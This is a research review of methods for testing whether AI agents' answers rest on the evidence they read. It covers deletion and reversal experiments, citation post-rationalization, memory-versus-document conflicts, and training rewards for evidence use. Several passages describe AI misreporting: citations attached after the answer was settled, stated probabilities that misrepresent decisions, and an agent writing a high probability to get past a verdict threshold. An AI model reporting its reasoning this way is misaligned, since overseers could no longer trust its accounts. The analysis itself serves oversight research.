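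The researchers took each document that the agent had read, deleted it, kept the run up to that point unchanged, and let the agent continue. They did this 23,322 times. For each deletion they measured the loss in the quality of the answer, the loss in the quality of the next search, and the number of extra turns. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and added them up. Because the observed ranges were −1 to 1, −1 to 1 and −2 to 3, a document with no effect scores:

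$$\frac{0 + 1}{2} + \frac{0 + 1}{2} + \frac{0 + 2}{5} = 1.4$$

The paper treats any document that scores above 1.4 as having helped the agent. To measure how useful each document was on its own, the researchers gave it to a separate reader along with the question. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.026. In 35.7 per cent of cases, a document the agent had read scored above 1.4 but didn't help the separate reader. The paper calls these documents "bridge evidence" and describes them as causally important but apparently useless.

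That conclusion is too strong. The average score over all the deletions was 1.391, slightly below the point of no effect, and the answers were on average very slightly better without the deleted document. If the replays scattered around 1.4, many would land above it by chance. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but they acknowledge that this doesn't make a model fully repeatable, and they report no replays with every document left in place. Even in a perfectly repeatable agent, deleting an irrelevant document changes the text the model reads, which might send the search in another direction. Random scatter would also push the correlation towards zero.

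Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn against treating the 35.7 per cent as a separate finding. Only 3.3 per cent of the documents helped the reader and 36.85 per cent scored above 1.4, so even if the two measures were unrelated, 35.6 per cent of documents would score above 1.4 without helping the reader.

They have better evidence that documents can steer a search. Names that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for names found only in irrelevant documents. This pattern was observed without an intervention, but it fits the Lingle case well. For the company, it means a log entry can matter even if it contains nothing about the outage, because it may have influenced where the agent looked next.

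### Citations that follow the words

Many agents cite a source for each statement, and a reader can open the source to check it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) points out that this check tests only whether the citation is correct, meaning that the source supports the statement. By the paper's definition, a citation is faithful only if the source also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write this down and then cite whichever document agrees. The citation would be correct but not faithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

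Researchers asked Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, to answer a question from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was chosen at random, in 57 per cent when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. The researchers took this as a sign that the model attaches citations by matching words, but they did not measure how often it would have cited the same passages without the added words.

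In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with that control on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

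Their measure has the same form as the difference between edited and control runs:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The main test added words to a passage that the model had received but not cited. Removing those words restores the original input exactly. Because the model always chose the most probable next word, it would then give its original answer again, which makes the control rate zero.

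The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages every time, because the researchers had selected them for that reason. After words were planted in them, it cited them somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. Planting words had made citations less common, so the high rate was not strong evidence of word matching.

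In the main test, the citation followed the planted words for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of the statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as about one citation in seven, but the pooled figure is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. On questions based on other web pages, the rate was 2.9 per cent.

They ran the same test on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from this model by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, some search steps, but it never rewarded citing the source the agent had used. None of the agents did detectably better than the original model. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. R-Search did 3.0 points worse on the web pages. All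 three agents had to answer from five fixed passages, so the test doesn't show how they cite sources they find themselves.

Khan and Bhuyan call a citation that follows the planted words unfaithful, but they acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the cartoon summary once it contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The test also measures how easily a citation moves, and a model whose citation moves may well have used the passage about Ledger the first time and cited it for that reason. To find out, the researchers would have had to change that passage and see whether the statement changed. Wallat and colleagues proposed this other condition but did not test it.

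For a more direct test of its own agent, the company could take a case where the agent answers yes and cites entry F-318, change only the time in that entry, and run the agent again. If the agent now answers no, the entry affected its answer. If it still answers yes and cites F-318, even though the entry no longer supports that answer, it probably added the citation after reaching its answer.

### Edits that leak or change too much

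All these tests assume that the edit changed only the intended evidence. While developing their experiment, Zhang and Li found that one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Their data files also came with summaries calculated before the edits, which would have shown the original evidence. They solved both problems by passing every version, including the original, through the same program, which removed the summaries and wrote all the files in the same way.

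The company could easily make a similar mistake. If it moves the failures to Thursday in the error log but leaves an alert from Friday evening in another file, an agent that still answers yes may be relying on the alert. An agent might also notice the contradiction and decide that someone has tampered with the log. The notice of restricted access in *DataTrace*'s test had a similar weakness, since it revealed to the agent that there was something to see.

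Other edits change more than they are meant to. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image generator to remove objects from pictures, which can also alter fine details elsewhere. As a control, the researchers had the generator reconstruct pictures without removing anything. They also checked 141 examples by hand and found that 87.9 per cent of the edits and their descriptions were correct. *MemoReason* (2026) notes a similar problem with text: when researchers generate a new passage to change a fact, they can also change the sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the steps needed to reach the answer.

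The sham in the video study doesn't rule this out, because its frames were intact. A scrambled frame may confuse the model that describes it, or may still contain clues, and the sham would reveal neither problem. Scrambling frames irrelevant to the question would be a useful extra control. If the answer changed just as often, the damage to the pictures would be responsible, rather than the loss of evidence.

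Zhang and Li's null edits are a partial safeguard of this kind. They show that renaming and reordering the data did not disturb the agents, but they don't rule out side effects from deleting a gene or swapping two genes. Their statistic also assumes that each question has one correct analysis, but two of the 18 questions allowed a second reasonable one. Excluding those two raises the share of reversals that the Claude agents followed from 61 to 65 per cent.

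### The original run and its reruns

Suppose the company reruns its agent 20 times with reversed logs, and it answers "no" 14 times. This is good evidence about how the agent tends to behave. But the company may want to know what the run that produced last week's report would have concluded from the reversed logs. A new run differs from that one in the model's random choices as well as in the logs.

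*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) shows how to keep those random choices fixed. A model gives each possible next word $i$ a probability $p_i$. The software can choose a word by drawing a random number $g_i$ for each one and taking the word with the highest total:

$$w = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

If the numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this picks each word in exact proportion to its probability. The company can save the numbers, change the logs and run the model again with the same numbers.

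Rerunning the agent on edited logs with the original random numbers can give a different result from a fresh run. Suppose the model's last step is to output yes or no, and the probability of yes is 60 per cent with the original logs and 30 per cent in a fresh run with the edited ones. If we take only the runs that originally ended in yes and reuse their random numbers with the edited logs, half of them still end in yes, because the random numbers that led to a yes the first time make another yes more likely.

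If nobody saved the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer values that would have produced the recorded text. It used this method to compare texts from before and after changes to a model's internal computation, and found that common changes had considerable side effects. Both methods need the model's probabilities for each word, which an ordinary trace doesn't contain. They also assume a particular way that chance enters the model's choices. Another way of drawing the random numbers could produce yes and no just as often in ordinary runs, but give different results for which of the original runs would have changed their answer if the evidence had been changed.

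## What if the agent already knew the answer?

Agent C knew that similar updates had repeatedly brought the site down, so it would have blamed Friday's update even if the logs had been empty. C's answer therefore counts as independent of the logs under a simple counterfactual test, even though C would have answered no if the logs had shown failures on Thursday.

If C had known nothing about earlier updates, it would still have answered yes from the logs, so by the same test its answer doesn't depend on its prior knowledge either. The test therefore gives the odd result that C's answer rests on neither source, even though both were good.

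### Two causes that are each enough

This is a case of overdetermination: two causes are present, and either alone would have produced the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. Either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold the table up alone. According to the encyclopedia, if a person has two reasons that would each be enough to cause a belief, the belief rests on both, as long as neither causes it deviantly.

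McCain's conditions give the same result for C. Let $L$ be 1 if the logs support yes and $K$ be 1 if C knows about the earlier updates, so that C answers yes when $\max(L, K) = 1$. With $K$ at 1, setting $L$ to 0 doesn't change the answer. But McCain also allows us to change the other causes first, as long as this wouldn't change the answer by itself. He calls the permitted settings the "redundancy range". Setting $K$ to 0 while the logs support yes leaves the answer at yes, so 0 is in the range. With $K$ at 0, C no longer answers yes if we set $L$ to 0, so the logs are an actual cause. The same steps with $L$ and $K$ exchanged show that C's prior knowledge is also an actual cause.

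In pre-emption, one cause acts before the other can. Korcz reports an example from Kvanvig in which a timer turns on a lamp at seven o'clock. If the timer had failed, someone in the room would have turned on the lamp instead, so it would have been on either way.

Suppose a sixth agent, F, checks its memory first. If it already has an answer, it still opens the logs, because the company requires it, but doesn't base its answer on them. It uses the logs only when it has no answer of its own. F knows about the earlier updates, so it answers yes from memory, and the logs are only a backup, like the person standing by the lamp.

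*The Library Theorem* (2026) describes something similar in agents that had to look up values on pages of text. When the content was familiar, the model often produced a plausible answer from memory before finishing the lookup, and then acted on that answer. In one setting, most trials ended without the agent reading any page of data. A trace would reveal those cases because it would show that no page was read, but it wouldn't reveal the same problem in F, which opens both logs.

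F is a problem for McCain's conditions. F's answer also follows $\max(L, K)$, so by the calculation above the logs count as an actual cause of it, just as they do for C. McCain says that Woodward's account of causation can handle pre-emption, and leaves the details to Woodward. At the least, the description of F would need another factor, such as whether F gave the logs any weight, and that weighing happens inside the model.

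### Reasons that would have caused the belief

Swain's theory of basing deliberately includes some reasons that had no effect. A belief can rest on a reason that is what he calls a pseudo-overdeterminant of it, which means roughly that:

- The reason did not cause the belief, and something else did.
- If the actual causes had been absent, but the person had still had both the reason and the belief, the reason would have caused the belief.

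For the second condition, Swain has us suppose that the actual cause was absent and that the person held the belief anyway. In the case of the superstitious lawyer, whose faith in the cards overcame his wish to think his client guilty, we suppose that there was no card reading and that he still believed his client innocent. This is easy to confuse with asking what he would have believed without the reading, when he would probably have given in to his wish. Because the wish would have prevented him from believing his client innocent, we have to suppose that it was absent too. Nothing would then have stopped the complicated line of reasoning from convincing him. Like Lehrer, Swain concludes that the lawyer's belief rests on the reasoning, but he reaches that conclusion by removing the obstacle that made the reasoning ineffective.

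Tolliver's objection uses the physics student who measured a pendulum's length and calculated the time of each swing. Tolliver argues that if she had never measured the length but still held both beliefs, her belief about the time would have caused her belief about the length, since she knows how to work out either from the other. So Swain's theory implies that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the time, even though she calculated the time from the length.

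The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Swain could reply by limiting how much we may change when we imagine the actual cause absent, and by ruling out new inferences. That would exclude the student's case, because she would have to infer the length from the time, which she never actually did. The lawyer's case would still be allowed, because he had already worked through his line of reasoning.

In a different counterexample, Korcz describes a doubtful lawyer who finds the same line of reasoning but rejects it because of how the cards were read. Without the card reading, her doubts would disappear and the reasoning would convince her. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief rests on reasoning she rejects. Korcz considers ways to repair the theory but expects further versions of the case to defeat them.

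F meets Swain's two conditions if it worked out what the logs implied but gave this no weight. If F had lacked its memory, it would have answered yes because of the logs. Swain's theory would therefore count F's answer as resting on the logs, even though F would have kept that answer if the logs had shown failures on Thursday. The company presumably wants more than this from an agent that investigates outages.

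### Memory and document

We can compare these agents by changing both of their sources. Each source can support yes, be absent, or be reversed so that it supports no. Suppose one more agent relies on memory alone, and that any agent with nothing to go on reports that it can't tell:

| Memory | Logs | Memory only | Logs only (A) | Either, logs win (C) | Either, memory wins (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
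| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Absent | Yes | Can't tell | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Absent | Yes | Can't tell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Absent | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Absent | No | Can't tell | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Absent | No | Can't tell | No | No |
| No | No | No | No | No | No |

The company can easily produce the first three rows, because it controls the logs. Those rows are enough to identify A and C, but the memory-only agent and F both answer yes in all three. Telling those two apart requires removing the memory, because F then uses the logs and the memory-only agent has nothing to use.

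Even the full table can't show how C reached its answer. C may have weighed both sources together, or it may have answered from memory and checked the logs only for contradictions, which would make the case closer to pre-emption. Either way, C would give the same nine answers.

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) defines a conflict as a case in which a model's answer to a question $q$ changes when it has a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$:

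$$f(q) \neq f(q; \mathcal{T})$$

When the two answers match, as C's do, there is no conflict by this definition. The match doesn't show which source the model used.

### Removing what a model knows

Researchers can't empty a model's memory the way the company can empty a log, but they have found several substitutes. One is to disguise the question. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with codes, their agents followed reversed data much more often. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) also hid recognisable names, and varied how much of the relevant text the model received. On a set of questions about scientific papers, hiding the names hurt performance more when less of the text was available. An agent that can use either its memory or the text would show this pattern, since losing one matters most when the other is missing too.

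Another option is to choose questions that models can't answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a test of how agents remember and combine facts from long texts, gave every question to three models without the text. It dropped 190 of the 1,604 questions because at least two models answered them correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the questions were written. Without tools, every agent scored below 2 per cent.

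Researchers can also choose a model that knows less. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of search agents, used Qwen3-32B to write answers from the evidence the agents found. With no evidence, Qwen3-32B answered 18.58 per cent of the questions exactly right, compared with 36.65 per cent for DeepSeek, which is why it was chosen. The paper takes the lower score as confirmation that Qwen3-32B's correct answers depend on the evidence. That goes too far, because the model could still answer almost a fifth of the questions from memory.

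In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) instead added knowledge to three models by training them further on cybersecurity documents, then compared each with its original version. Each question came with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents the model had never seen. The researchers used four existing methods to score how much each passage contributed to the answer, mostly by measuring how far the answer's probability fell when passages were removed.

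The three methods that relied on the answer's probability tended to give lower scores after the extra training. A low score could therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant, or that the model had already learned its contents. Trinh and colleagues point out that deleting a passage from the text doesn't remove it from the model. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training documents, but did about as well as guessing, with a best result of 52 per cent.

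They regard the lower scores as a failure of the methods, because the passage still supports the answer. That is right if the scores are meant to measure support, but not necessarily if they are meant to measure influence. If the trained model behaves like F, the passage stopped affecting its answer, and a low score is correct. If it behaves like C, the passage may have contributed as much as before. Removing the passage gives the same result in both cases.

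### Two documents with the same fact

The same problem can arise without any prior knowledge. Suppose a monitoring report also gives the time of the first failure, and agent A reads both the report and the error log. If the company removes only one of them, A can still get the time from the other, so it still answers yes. The company would have to remove both to find out that A needed the time.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how often this happens with long documents that contain both text and images. The researchers selected questions for which the model's input contained the same fact in more than one place. They masked only the benchmark's listed source, then every copy of the fact. For 41 to 56 per cent of these questions, masking only the listed source made it seem unnecessary, but masking every copy changed the answer. Random masks of the same size changed only 3.7 to 10.1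 per cent of answers, so the size of the masks doesn't explain the result.

Duplicate evidence may also explain why masking changed few diagnoses in *DataTrace*. *DataTrace* suggests a stronger test, replacing the evidence with a decoy instead of hiding it. In the outage example, the company could change the time in the error log and leave the report alone. If the agent pointed out the mismatch, that would show it had compared the log with the report.

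Another approach is to share the credit among the sources. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is calculated by adding the sources one at a time, recording how much each improves the result, and averaging each source's improvement over every possible order. With the error log and the report, whichever comes first makes the answer possible and the second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

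*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to groups of agents. In one example, three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the score at 14, so a test that removes agents one at a time gives each agent zero credit. The Shapley value gives each agent 14/3, or about 4.7.

This avoids the absurd result that none of the sources mattered, but it requires many more runs. Ten documents can be combined in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways. The value also depends only on what the agent answers with each combination, so if A settled on its answer after reading the error log and then skimmed the report, the log and the report would still get equal credit.

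### When memory and text disagree

If the two sources conflict, an agent's answer can show which one it favours. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other works. Before each question, the model received a sentence that stated a wrong answer as fact. In a second test, the model first answered from memory, and the sentence then arrived as a new source that disagreed. A third test used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the sentence:

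| Model | Sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

About a quarter of DeepSeek's responses in the second test chose neither answer, so it kept its own answer only about 21 per cent of the time. In the same test, models gave up well-known facts less often than obscure ones. Claude followed the sentence for 95 per cent of the questions about the least popular subjects and 72 per cent of those about the most popular.

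So whether a model behaves more like C or F depends heavily on its instructions and on whether it has already given an answer. The models also had fewer correct answers to abandon than the table suggests, because they answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without a document.

These models abandoned their prior knowledge much more often than Zhang and Li's agents, which followed reversed data in 61 per cent of runs. The models were given sentences that stated the new answer outright, whereas the agents had to work it out from a large data file. The agents could usually do the analysis, but having to do it gave them more opportunity to fall back on what they knew. An agent investigating an outage usually has to work out the answer too, because error logs rarely state the cause outright.

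Contradicting a record may also have a stronger effect than removing it. In *From Evidence to Action*, changing a decisive record so that the action was no longer allowed made agents 55 to 70 percentage points less likely to act, while removing the record made them 37 to 45 points less likely. An agent like C would respond only to the contradiction. However, the researchers contradicted the record in only 22 of the 43 cases, so the selection of cases may explain part of the difference.

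### When keeping the answer is reasonable

A model that keeps its answer when a document contradicts it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much the document should matter. Let $U$ mean that the update caused the outage, and let $E$ be a log that puts the first failure on Thursday:

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(\neg U \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid \neg U)}$$

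Suppose C's knowledge of earlier outages makes it 95 per cent confident that the update caused this one, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the server's clock is often wrong, a log like this might be only five times as likely if the update didn't cause the outage as if it did. The odds fall to 19 to 5, so C should still be 79 per cent confident and answer yes. If the clock is very reliable and the log is a hundred times as likely if the update wasn't the cause, the odds fall to 19 to 100, so C should be only 16 per cent confident and answer no.

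A reversal test that counts only the final answer would mark C as ignoring the unreliable log, although the log reduced its confidence by 16 percentage points. The company could learn more by recording the agent's confidence and varying how reliable the log appears. When Zhang and Li asked for confidence ratings, the Claude agents' average fell from 90 out of 100 on the original data to 69 after a withdrawal and 77 after a reversal. These averages include runs in which the agent changed its answer, so they don't show how much confidence fell when the agent kept its answer.

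Older models did not follow Bayes' rule very closely. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for answers and confidence ratings with different kinds of evidence. On science questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 92.5 per cent with no evidence, 87.5 per cent with conflicting evidence, and 86.1 per cent with evidence about another question, which should have had no effect. A drop in confidence may therefore be a reaction only to the presence of extra text, not to what it says.

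Whether an agent should use its prior knowledge also depends on what the user asked. If the company asks what caused the outage, C is right to use everything it knows. If it asks what the logs show, C should report that even if it thinks the logs are wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines tasks like the second, in which models had to report what a document claimed. When the claim conflicted with the model's own view, a Claude Sonnet model reported it as written 66.7 per cent of the time. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 10.3 per cent, because the model judged the source's credibility and often treated it as a parody or a thought experiment. Doubting an unreliable source can be sensible, but the model did so instead of reporting the claim as asked.

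C can use its prior knowledge and still pass Zhang and Li's test of evidence-grounded accuracy, but only if it says so. If the logs are empty and C simply answers yes, it fails because it hasn't flagged the missing evidence, even though it would have changed its answer if the logs had contradicted it. It passes if it writes, "The logs are empty, but similar updates have brought the site down before, so the update is the likely cause."

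## What could be added to a trace to make it show more?

Agent C's trace is more useful if it includes a true statement that the logs are empty. Some developers have gone further by training agents to react to evidence and cite it. Others make agents record their confidence before and after each finding, have them answer by writing a program, or pass the finished answer to a separate verifier.

### Training an agent to use what it finds

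Proof-of-Use, the training method Ma and colleagues designed to prevent tool-call hacking, gives an identifier to every web page or paragraph that a tool returns. Before the agent reasons about a tool's results, it must state whether they were helpful. If it says they were, it must also list the identifiers of the items it is relying on.

One of the three parts of the training reward is the citation reward $R_{\text{cite}}$. It is +1 for a step if the statement has the right format, the agent cites something exactly when it says yes, and every cited identifier exists. Otherwise it is −1. This checks only structure, so an agent could pass by saying yes and citing an item at random.

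The second part rewards the agent for reacting to altered evidence:

$$R_{\text{pt}} = s\,(q' - q)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model says the real results were helpful, and $q'$ is the same probability after the software alters them. If the agent said yes, the software replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated topic and sets $s$ to −1, so the agent gets a higher reward the further the probability falls. If the agent said no, the software replaces one of the items with an invented passage that looks relevant and sets $s$ to +1, so the reward is higher the further the probability rises.

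The third part, $R_a$, combines two scores for the final answer: how well the cited evidence supports it, according to a model judge, and whether it is correct. Correctness counts for more as the agent improves. If the format is valid, the total is the average of the three parts:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pt}} + R_a}{3}$$

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with a version of DeepResearcher retrained with the same tools but rewarded only for format and answers. On two sets of questions that require several facts, Proof-of-Use scored 54.9 and 68.3 for word overlap with the correct answers, and DeepResearcher scored 50.3 and 61.2. When a tool returned only the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent, unlike DeepResearcher, wrote that it had found nothing relevant and tried another tool.

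These results are encouraging, but the reward for reacting to altered evidence measures only how much the agent's verdict on helpfulness changes, and doesn't involve the final answer. Suppose agent B learns to say that the error log is helpful with a probability of 0.9, and that a page of recipes is helpful with a probability of 0.1. It cites the log correctly and then blames the update, as it always does. On a case where the update was to blame, it earns 1 for its citation, 0.8 for reacting to the altered evidence and 1 for its answer, an average of 0.93. Agent A would earn the same. An agent whose verdict never changed would earn 0.67, so B does learn something from the reward, but only to recognise a relevant log.

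The training would penalise B on cases where the logs pointed to another cause, because its answer would be wrong and the cited log wouldn't support it. The altered evidence never creates such a case. An error log that puts the first failure on Thursday is just as relevant as the original, so an agent should call both helpful. The reward can also encourage an agent to call an invented passage helpful, because the passage only has to look relevant.

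This part of the training can establish something closer to the doxastic account than to the causal one. Korcz requires that the recognition of a good reason come from the reason itself, and an agent whose verdict changes with the evidence comes closer to meeting that requirement than one that praises every log. On the causal account, the company would still have to find out whether the verdict, or the log behind it, affects the answer.

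### Rewarding changes in the answer

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, aim at the answer directly. They delete the passages an agent has retrieved just before it answers, leave its written reasoning in place, and check whether the answer changes. Doing this for every training run would be slow, so they train a probe to predict the result from the model's activations. A second probe predicts whether the model could have answered without searching. A correct answer that follows a search then earns:

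$$1 + \lambda\, d\,(1 - b) - \eta\, c$$

Here $d$ is the predicted probability that deleting the passages would change the answer, and $b$ is the predicted probability that the model already knew the answer. The penalty $c$ is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are weights.

To test the trained agents, the researchers replaced the fact that gave the answer in questions the agents had searched for and answered correctly. On one set of questions, the larger Search-G1 model kept its original answer 2.8 per cent of the time. Search-R1, an agent trained mainly on correct answers, did so 4.6 per cent of the time, and the same model without this training did so 6.1 per cent of the time. The differences are small because even the untrained model nearly always followed the new evidence.

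Because of the factor $1 - b$, the agent gets little reward for relying on evidence when it can already answer correctly without it. That makes sense for a search agent, which can save time by not searching. It is less useful to the company, which wants its agent to read the logs especially when the agent is already confident about what they contain.

Deleting the passages can also fail to reveal that an answer depends on them. If agent A has copied the time of the first failure into its reasoning, deleting the log won't change its answer, even though the answer still rests on the log. A reward based on this test could discourage agents from writing down the evidence they use.

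Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, reward each step of a run instead. They compare how probable the agent's next reasoning and search query are with the latest results visible and with them hidden, and they give a larger reward when seeing the results makes that text more probable. But this would also reward agent B for copying log entries into its reasoning, because the exact entries are much easier to predict when the log is visible. Guo and colleagues add a reward for the correct answer, but B would get that too whenever its habit happened to produce the correct answer.

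Training can also make the measurements less reliable, so a company can't rely on a single test of a probe while the agent is still learning. When Cheng and colleagues stopped updating their probe, its AUROC for predicting whether an answer depended on the evidence fell to about 0.6 late in training. It stayed near 0.9 when they refitted the probe to the changed model.

A model judge that supplies the reward can also fail by giving higher scores to answers that only look better supported. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a check for this that uses questions whose supporting documents all derive from one original source, so no truthful answer can earn more than 3 on the judge's seven-point scale. A higher score means that the judge made a mistake or that the agent has learned to present copies of one report as independent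 confirmation. The company could run a similar check by including outages that its logs can't explain, where the best honest answer is that the agent can't tell.

### Recording beliefs before and after the evidence

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes a scientific research agent state its beliefs as it works. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a written reason. When it gets a result, it attaches the result to a hypothesis, notes whether the result supports or counts against it, and gives a new probability. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can also set aside a hypothesis it can't test further.

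For the outage, agent A might register a probability of 0.5 that the update was to blame and raise it to 0.95 after reading the error log. The odds would have risen from 1:1 to 19:1, so by Bayes' rule, A would have treated the log as 19 times as likely if the update was the cause as if it wasn't. The company could ask whether that is reasonable, which it couldn't do if A had only called the log "good evidence". If agent B honestly registered 0.95 before opening any logs, its trace would show that it had already made up its mind.

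The protocol also makes the record harder to alter. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain. The chain doesn't guarantee that the entries are true. Someone who controls the whole record could also rebuild the chain, unless another party keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave agents running on GPT-5.5 open questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces prefers, and why. In one run, after testing, an agent lowered the probability it gave a standard explanation from electron theory from 0.50 to 0.14, and raised that of another hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83. For one question, the researchers also ran a planning-style agent, which had the same model and research tools but worked by making, carrying out and revising a plan. They ran each agent three times.

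Of the planning agent's classified steps, 83 per cent were tests and none were belief updates. With the protocol, a belief update followed new evidence 78 per cent of the time. Much of this difference comes from the tools. The protocol gave its agent a command that attaches evidence and records a new probability. If the probability changed, the researchers counted one use of the command as both evidence and a belief update. The planning agent had no such command, and it might still have changed its mind without writing a number. The comparison shows that an agent will record its beliefs when given a way to do so, but not that its conclusions then depend more on the evidence.

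The agent also writes the numbers in the record itself rather than calculating them with a formula, and for most kinds of result it certifies that its own evidence is trustworthy. Agent B could intend from the start to blame the update, register 0.5, read the logs, write 0.95 and declare the hypothesis supported. The rule that a verdict needs a probability of at least 0.8 doesn't prevent this, because it only requires B to write a high enough number before its verdict.

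In the main runs, no hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough.

This record is most useful for Tolliver's account of basing, which requires that a reason be able to raise the person's confidence. If the agent reports its confidence sincerely, the record shows whether a log raised it. The record is weaker evidence for the causal account, because it shows that the agent's confidence changed after it saw the evidence, but not what caused the change.

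### Do stated probabilities account for decisions?

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) describes a case in which models' decisions changed much more than their stated probabilities. Aggarwal asked 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could answer, search for more information, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They answered 6.5 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0 per cent when they also saw a panel of technical indicators. Yet the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50 per cent rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

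In another experiment, models answered about as often when shown panels of invented figures (36.8 per cent) as when shown panels of real ones (37.6 per cent). Three Claude models accounted for most of the panels' effect, while several other models never answered or nearly always did. Someone who read only the probabilities would have missed most of the panel's effect on the models that reacted to it.

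The protocol's thresholds would have blocked most of these answers, since a probability of 58 per cent is too low for a verdict. But an agent could get past the thresholds by reporting a higher probability.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, provide a more general test. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same probability of 30 per cent but diagnoses the condition only in the first group. If patients in the first group are more often ill, the model's decision must have used information that its stated probability left out. A probability that captured everything relevant would satisfy:

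$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

This means that once we know the stated probability $p$, the decision $a$ tells us nothing more about the patient's true condition $\theta$.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning. So for GPT-5, the stronger model, the stated probability already contained most of the information in the decision. Yamin and colleagues note that a model could pass their tests and still deliberately misreport its beliefs.

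The company could apply the same idea to its agent's past reports. If the agent's verdicts predicted the true cause better than its recorded probabilities did, the verdicts would contain information that the probabilities lack. But Agent B might pass this test, because a verdict that is always yes carries no information about the cause.

### Answering with a program

An agent can also write a program that computes the answer from the data, and submit the program's output. For the outage, the agent could write one like the company's earlier program, which printed "yes" if the first failure came within ten minutes after the update. Data-flow tracking could show which files this program read, but the company can also run it on other logs. If the log is changed so that the first failure comes on Thursday, the program prints "no". The company doesn't have to run the agent again, and an ordinary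 program like this one gives the same result every time it runs on the same log.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) sets out what a record of such a computation should contain. The record should state every step in a form a computer can run, using only tables and columns that exist. The steps should do what the user asked, rerunning them on the same data should give the same result, and the reported answer should match that result. Someone else should be able to inspect the whole record. The agent writes its plan in an "execution contract", which includes the tables it will use, how it will combine them and which rows it will leave out.

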